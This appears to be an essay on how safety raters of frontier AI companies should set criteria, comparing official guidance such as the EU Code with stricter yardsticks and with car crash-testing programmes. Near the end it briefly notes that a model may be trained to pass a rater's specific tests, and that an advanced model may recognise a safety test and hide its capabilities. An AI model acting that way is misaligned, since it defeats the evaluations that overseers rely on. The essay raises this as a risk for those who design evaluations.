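Whether a company signed official guidance can be a poor predictor of its overall grade. Mistral signed the entire Code and joined the Seoul commitments, but it published no safety framework and came last in the Summer 2026 Index. Meta refused to sign the Code and came fourth. If the Institute had graded companies only on whether they accepted official guidance, it would have put Mistral ahead of Meta.

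Guidance can also affect grades by determining what raters can see. The Code chairs reduced what signatories must publish, and the companies that answered the Institute's survey did so voluntarily. xAI took part in the previous edition but did not answer the survey in 2026. If more companies publish only the required summaries, raters will have to give low marks for missing information or guess at what the full documents contain.

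## Should raters ask for more than governments did?

Suppose a group of experts lists 20 practices that would make frontier AI safer. Officials negotiate with the developers and keep ten of the practices in the published guidance. Company X does exactly those ten. Company Y does nine of them, plus seven of the ten that officials left out.

| Yardstick | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance (10 practices) | 10 of 10, or 100% | 9 of 10, or 90% |
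| The experts' full list (20 practices) | 10 of 20, or 50% | 16 of 20, or 80% |

X ranks first under the guidance, but Y ranks first under the full list. Both companies follow the same nine practices, so the second ranking is better only if the seven practices that only Y follows prevent more harm than the one that only X follows. If X lets outsiders test every model before release, and Y publishes seven kinds of report that few people read, X may well be safer, in which case the longer list has made the ranking worse. If Y's seven include strong security for model weights, Y is probably safer.

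It also matters why the officials dropped ten practices. They may have given in to the companies, or decided that some practices did not work or that another law already covered them. A company's objection is weak evidence either way, since a practice that developers dislike can be useless as well as expensive.

### Reasons to use official guidance

People disagree about how much risk a company may impose on others. A public process has a better claim to settle that than the unelected staff of a nonprofit rater, because governments answer to voters, at least indirectly. The Code chairs also had to read comments from hundreds of organisations, whereas a rater can add a criterion after one meeting.

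Official guidance is also a steadier target. A company that knows the criteria in advance can hire people and build systems to meet them. When a rater adds indicators between editions, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2026, a company's grade can fall even if its practices have not changed. If several raters used the same official list, readers could also compare their results directly, which is impossible with the gradings published so far.

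A grade based on guidance linked to a law can indicate legal risk. A supplier that scores badly against the Code may have trouble showing that it complies with the AI Act, while a low mark on a rater's own list doesn't indicate that risk.

A rater who starts from someone else's list also has less room for personal preferences. They cannot add a practice because a favoured company follows it, though someone still has to interpret each item and decide how much it counts.

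Guidance written with developers can include things that outsiders would have missed. Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk management standards rarely include the kind of outside testing found in some developers' frameworks, and that the best-known standards do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. The standards also predate general-purpose AI, and the international body ISO reviews its standards only every five years. A rater who ignored the developers and borrowed everything from older industries could end up with a worse list of criteria.

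These arguments are stronger for the Code, which has a fair claim to public legitimacy, than for a pact that Meta's chief executive drafted, which has a much weaker one. Raters also need less authority than regulators. They cannot fine a company or take its model off the market, so they need no public mandate to ask for more than governments did. That would change if insurers or ministries began to require a minimum grade, since a private rater would then have some of a regulator's power.

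The developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but others have evidence too. In the public comments that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. This only partly answers the argument, because citations are a poor measure of what a company knows about its own unreleased models.

A developer's claim that a practice is impractical becomes less convincing once a competitor adopts it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this point about commitments such as detailed thresholds and outside auditors. A rater can therefore ask for a practice that one developer already follows, and need not claim to understand the technology better than the industry does. The rater would still have to check that the practice suits companies of other sizes and kinds.

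### Reasons to go beyond it

The Midas Project's objection to auditing applies equally to grading. A perfect mark against a hollow standard shows only that the company met that standard. Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to "converge on the weakest rules". Her examples don't prove this, since some frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached. But she also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write. It found that the effectiveness of safety frameworks remains uncertain. A company could therefore fully follow official guidance on frameworks without anyone knowing how much safer that makes its models.

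A more demanding comparison comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, though the views are their own. They reviewed the frameworks that five developers had in early 2025 and found that these fell short of basic practice in mature industries:

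- **Petroleum.** Companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find dangers that nobody had formally recorded. Managers must then either plan a remedy or explicitly accept the risk.
- **Nuclear power.** Operators must understand their plants so well, and have so many backup safeguards, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures.
- **Spaceflight.** NASA frequently publishes its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk that would make it stop.

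Collman and his co-authors want AI developers to estimate the total risk they create, how reliable their safeguards are, and how often their tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They also want developers to state how much remaining risk they will accept and explain how they reached each number. None of the five frameworks described a process for producing such estimates. Companies have since revised their frameworks, but the Code still does not specify what probability of catastrophe is too high. A rater who wants these numbers has to ask for more than governments did.

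The comparison is obviously weak in one respect, because an AI developer has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Collman and colleagues reply that a company should give a number even if it is a guess, because publishing it lets other people find the mistaken assumptions behind it. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but a rater who awards marks for having a number rewards a company that invents a small one. To avoid this, the rater would have to grade the reasoning, which takes more expertise and probably access to unpublished evidence.

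They also doubt that developers can currently build adequate safeguards against a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. On that view, every company working towards such a system should get a failing grade. That grade could matter to a government deciding whether to allow the work, but it would not help a hospital choose between two suppliers.

### What a stricter yardstick can get wrong

In the worked example, X has reached the top of the scale, but no real company has come close. Until one does, adding criteria will mostly lower everyone's marks. It can still change the ranking if the companies differ most on the practices that the guidance omits, as X and Y do. Before adding a criterion, a rater should therefore check whether some companies meet it and others do not.

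A criterion that no company can meet doesn't help readers compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's latest Index gave six companies an F for existential safety. Readers learn from those grades that the industry is unprepared, but little about how the six companies differ. Partial credit helps show those differences. A rater could give some marks for a published plan to control very capable AI, more for a plan that outside experts have reviewed, and full marks only for one that the company has shown to work.

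Raters also have interests. The Future of Life Institute takes part in EU policy debates while grading companies that the EU regulates. Suppose a rater campaigns for a clause in the Code, fails to persuade the drafters, and then adds it to its grading criteria. A company that follows the Code in full would then lose marks for not doing something the drafters chose not to include. The clause may still be a good one, but readers should know its history. Donors can also influence a nonprofit's priorities, and some may want AI development to slow down regardless of what any one company does.

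Using official guidance does not remove the problem, because adopting a lenient standard is also a choice, and one that suits the companies. Raters can deal with the problem more directly by labelling each criterion with its source, such as the Code, another industry or the rater's own judgement. Anyone who distrusted the rater could then remove the criteria the rater added and recalculate the score. For Company Y, they would see both the 90% and the 80%.

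### Grading adherence and adequacy separately

A company can keep all its safety commitments even if they are too weak. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore has separate categories for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Effectiveness is whether a safety framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company will follow it, which depends partly on how hard the commitments are to meet and whether the responsible staff have enough power. Assurance is whether outsiders can check either of these.

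Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows why it is useful to grade adherence and effectiveness separately. The new policy is easier to keep, so its adherence grade might rise while its effectiveness grade falls. An average of the two could stay the same and hide the most important change to the policy.

Graders assess effectiveness by checking whether the company's tests and thresholds logically lead to a lower risk of catastrophe. Alaga and colleagues deliberately avoid tying this criterion to current best practice. They consider it possible that the ideal framework would forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. Under this rubric, a company gets no automatic credit for following negotiated guidance.

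Their adherence category concerns a company's own framework, but a rater could apply the same idea to government guidance. X would get full marks for following the guidance and a lower grade on whether the ten practices are enough. A buyer who cares about legal compliance could use the first grade, and an official considering stricter rules could use the second.

This design makes disagreements about the standard visible but doesn't settle them, because somebody still has to decide what is adequate. Alaga and colleagues admit that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that few people could credibly apply them. They suggest three methods. Outside researchers could fill in a survey; experts could grade separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade again; or an auditor with access to confidential documents and key staff could do the grading. The workshop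 would expose weak reasoning, but only the audit would reveal what a company had left out of its public documents.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, sometimes gives a model two ratings, one with standard equipment and one with an optional safety pack, according to CarExpert. Buyers can see both what the manufacturer can do and what it includes by default. AI raters could likewise grade Anthropic's legally binding framework separately from its voluntary policy.

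### Standards from an independent body

A rater could also use standards written by a third party instead of negotiated guidance or its own preferences. Gallagher's model is US financial accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules for company accounts, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Companies prepare their own accounts, and auditors check them against rules the companies did not write.

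An AI version of the board could decide, for example, how long outside testers need with a model. Developers would give evidence, but the board would decide. Raters could then grade companies against a standard stricter than current guidance without writing it themselves.

Other proposals would have several bodies instead of one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggest that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private organisations to compete over how to achieve them. Ball proposes that developers could seek certification from a government-authorised private body. In return, they would be protected from some lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. He wants several bodies because nobody yet knows which approach works best, and he thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly.

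Competition among certifiers could speed up improvement, but it also lets a developer look for the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, though much would depend on whether the government was willing to withdraw a certifier's authorisation. A single board leaves developers no choice of certifier, but lobbyists then need to influence only one body, and any mistake it makes affects every company.

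Accounting is easier to standardise than AI safety. Accounts mostly record things that have already happened, in a common unit, and a bankruptcy can expose a bad rule. An AI standards board would have to write rules for disasters that nobody has seen, and many of the people qualified to help would be current or former employees of developers. It would also need to revise its rules much faster than ISO does. No such board exists yet, so raters have to find their criteria elsewhere.

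### Restoring what drafters deleted

The Code's published drafts are one source of stricter requirements. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, which Küsters wrote for the think tank Centre for European Policy in March 2025, says the third draft largely codified what big American technology companies already did. He objected to several changes from earlier versions, including looser rules on external audits, which he thought favoured dominant companies because they can more easily do audits internally.

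A rater could use measures that the chairs deleted or weakened as criteria. Experts appointed by the European Commission once thought these measures worth including, so the rater would not have invented them. Companies would also have had a chance to object to them in public.

But deletion does not show that a measure was good. The Code's performance indicators were easy to game, so a rater who restored them would be repeating a mistake. The duty to publish full frameworks is a better candidate for restoring, because the chairs' reason for narrowing it was legal. If the drafters said they deleted a practice because it did not reduce risk, a rater would need new evidence to restore it.

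This approach works only where drafts are public, so it cannot recover anything from the Seoul negotiations. It also misses any measure that officials left out of a first draft because they expected companies to object.

### How car raters went beyond the law

European crash tests are a close precedent for restoring what lobbying had removed. Ward wrote *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, an account from the winning side, as head of Global NCAP, which promotes such tests worldwide. Until the 1990s, European law required a test in which a car hit a solid wall head-on at 50 km/h, but the test did not assess whether the passenger compartment collapsed. National research laboratories designed a more realistic test, in which 40% of the car's front strikes a deformable barrier at 56 km/h.

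In December 1994, under heavy lobbying from carmakers, the European Commission proposed an easier test that most models were known to pass. It also lowered the barrier in a new side-impact test from the 300 mm the experts recommended to 260 mm, so the barrier would hit a stiffer part of the car. The Commission conceded it had no experimental results to support 260 mm. In 1996, the European Parliament voted unanimously to restore the experts' versions of both tests, which became law for new models in October 1998.

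Raters had helped make this possible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and an Australian programme were already running the 40% test at 64 km/h by 1995. The experts could therefore point to these programmes when told that the test needed more research. Euro NCAP, which published its first results in 1997, also chose 64 km/h. Because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, its test involved about 30% more energy than the upcoming legal test.

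Carmakers were hostile to Euro NCAP's crash tests at first. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, none of the first seven small cars earned the maximum of four stars, and leading carmakers called four stars impossible. A Volvo earned them five months later. Max Mosley, Euro NCAP's first president, recalls in Euro NCAP's *Safety Does Sell* that Renault then split from the other carmakers and supported the tests. Its Laguna became the first car with five stars in 2001, and sales rose within weeks. A standard that looks impossible may therefore only be one that no company has tried to meet. However, carmakers already knew how to strengthen a car body, while AI developers do not know how to do everything that raters ask.

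The American tests also show what happens when companies reach the top of a rating scale. By 2012, nearly all new cars did well in IIHS's original frontal test, but people were still dying in crashes in those cars. IIHS studied the crashes and introduced a harder test, in which only 25% of the car's front hits a rigid barrier. Its president said most carmakers designed vehicles "to ace" the existing tests, Automotive Fleet reported. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good or acceptable rating, according to Claims Journal (2012). Today virtually every vehicle IIHS tests is rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*.

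Some of the early improvement was narrower than the ratings suggested. The test struck only the driver's side, and some manufacturers strengthened only that side. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for drivers, and only one would have earned a good rating. This was not simply cheating, because IIHS had encouraged quick fixes on the driver's side. IIHS added a passenger-side test the next year. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass the particular tests that a rater uses.

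Ratings also have little effect on a company whose customers do not care about them. According to Auto Express' *One-star Euro NCAP rating for new Dacia Jogger doesn't faze manufacturer*, the low-cost brand Dacia has a policy of "not chasing safety stars", and an executive said its buyers would not pay for the electronic aids that earn them. Its Sandero remained one of Europe's best-selling cars. In 2024, Euro NCAP gave Dacia's Duster three stars. Motor1 noted that the car met the legal requirements for driver-assistance technology but offered little more. A rating based only on those requirements would have given it full marks for driver assistance.

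### Where the comparison with cars fails

Car raters can check whether their extra demands save lives. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) compares death rates in vehicles that IIHS rated good with those in vehicles it rated lower. It estimates that improvements made in response to IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The study did not adjust for differences such as drivers' ages, but earlier studies that did mostly found similar effects. All three researchers work for IIHS, and government rules may also have caused some of the improvement.

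The original frontal test accounts for about 24,900 of the lives saved, and the passenger-side test for 185. The passenger-side test is much newer, which explains part of the gap, but the measured death rate for people wearing seat belts was also only 3% lower in vehicles rated good. A rater who weighted the two tests equally would badly misjudge their importance. AI raters could easily make the same mistake with Company Y's seven extra practices, because they have no record of catastrophes to check their weights against.

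The evidence differs too. A crash test measures what a car does, whereas most AI gradings assess what a company has written. Anyone can buy the car and repeat the test, but a company's riskiest models may be unreleased. A car also cannot detect the barrier and behave better than it would on the road, whereas an advanced model may recognise a safety test and hide what it can do.

Society also had time to learn from car crashes. Collman and colleagues note that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt arrived. Many died, but no crash could end civilisation. If the worst AI accidents could, raters cannot wait to learn from deaths where their tests fall short, as IIHS did with its first test. They have to add criteria on weaker evidence, and some of those criteria will turn out to be useless.

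Star ratings for car safety worked best for car buyers. According to the European Commission's road safety site, manufacturers came to advertise their stars for protecting occupants but responded very poorly to pedestrian safety tests. Fewer than 7% of the cars tested had earned three stars in those tests, and only one had earned four. The Commission expected improvement only once a new law took effect. The severe risks of frontier AI resemble the danger to pedestrians, because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not have chosen the model that made it possible. A hospital buying an AI service gains little from its supplier's stronger safeguards against biological weapons, so customers alone are unlikely to push developers far beyond what the law requires.
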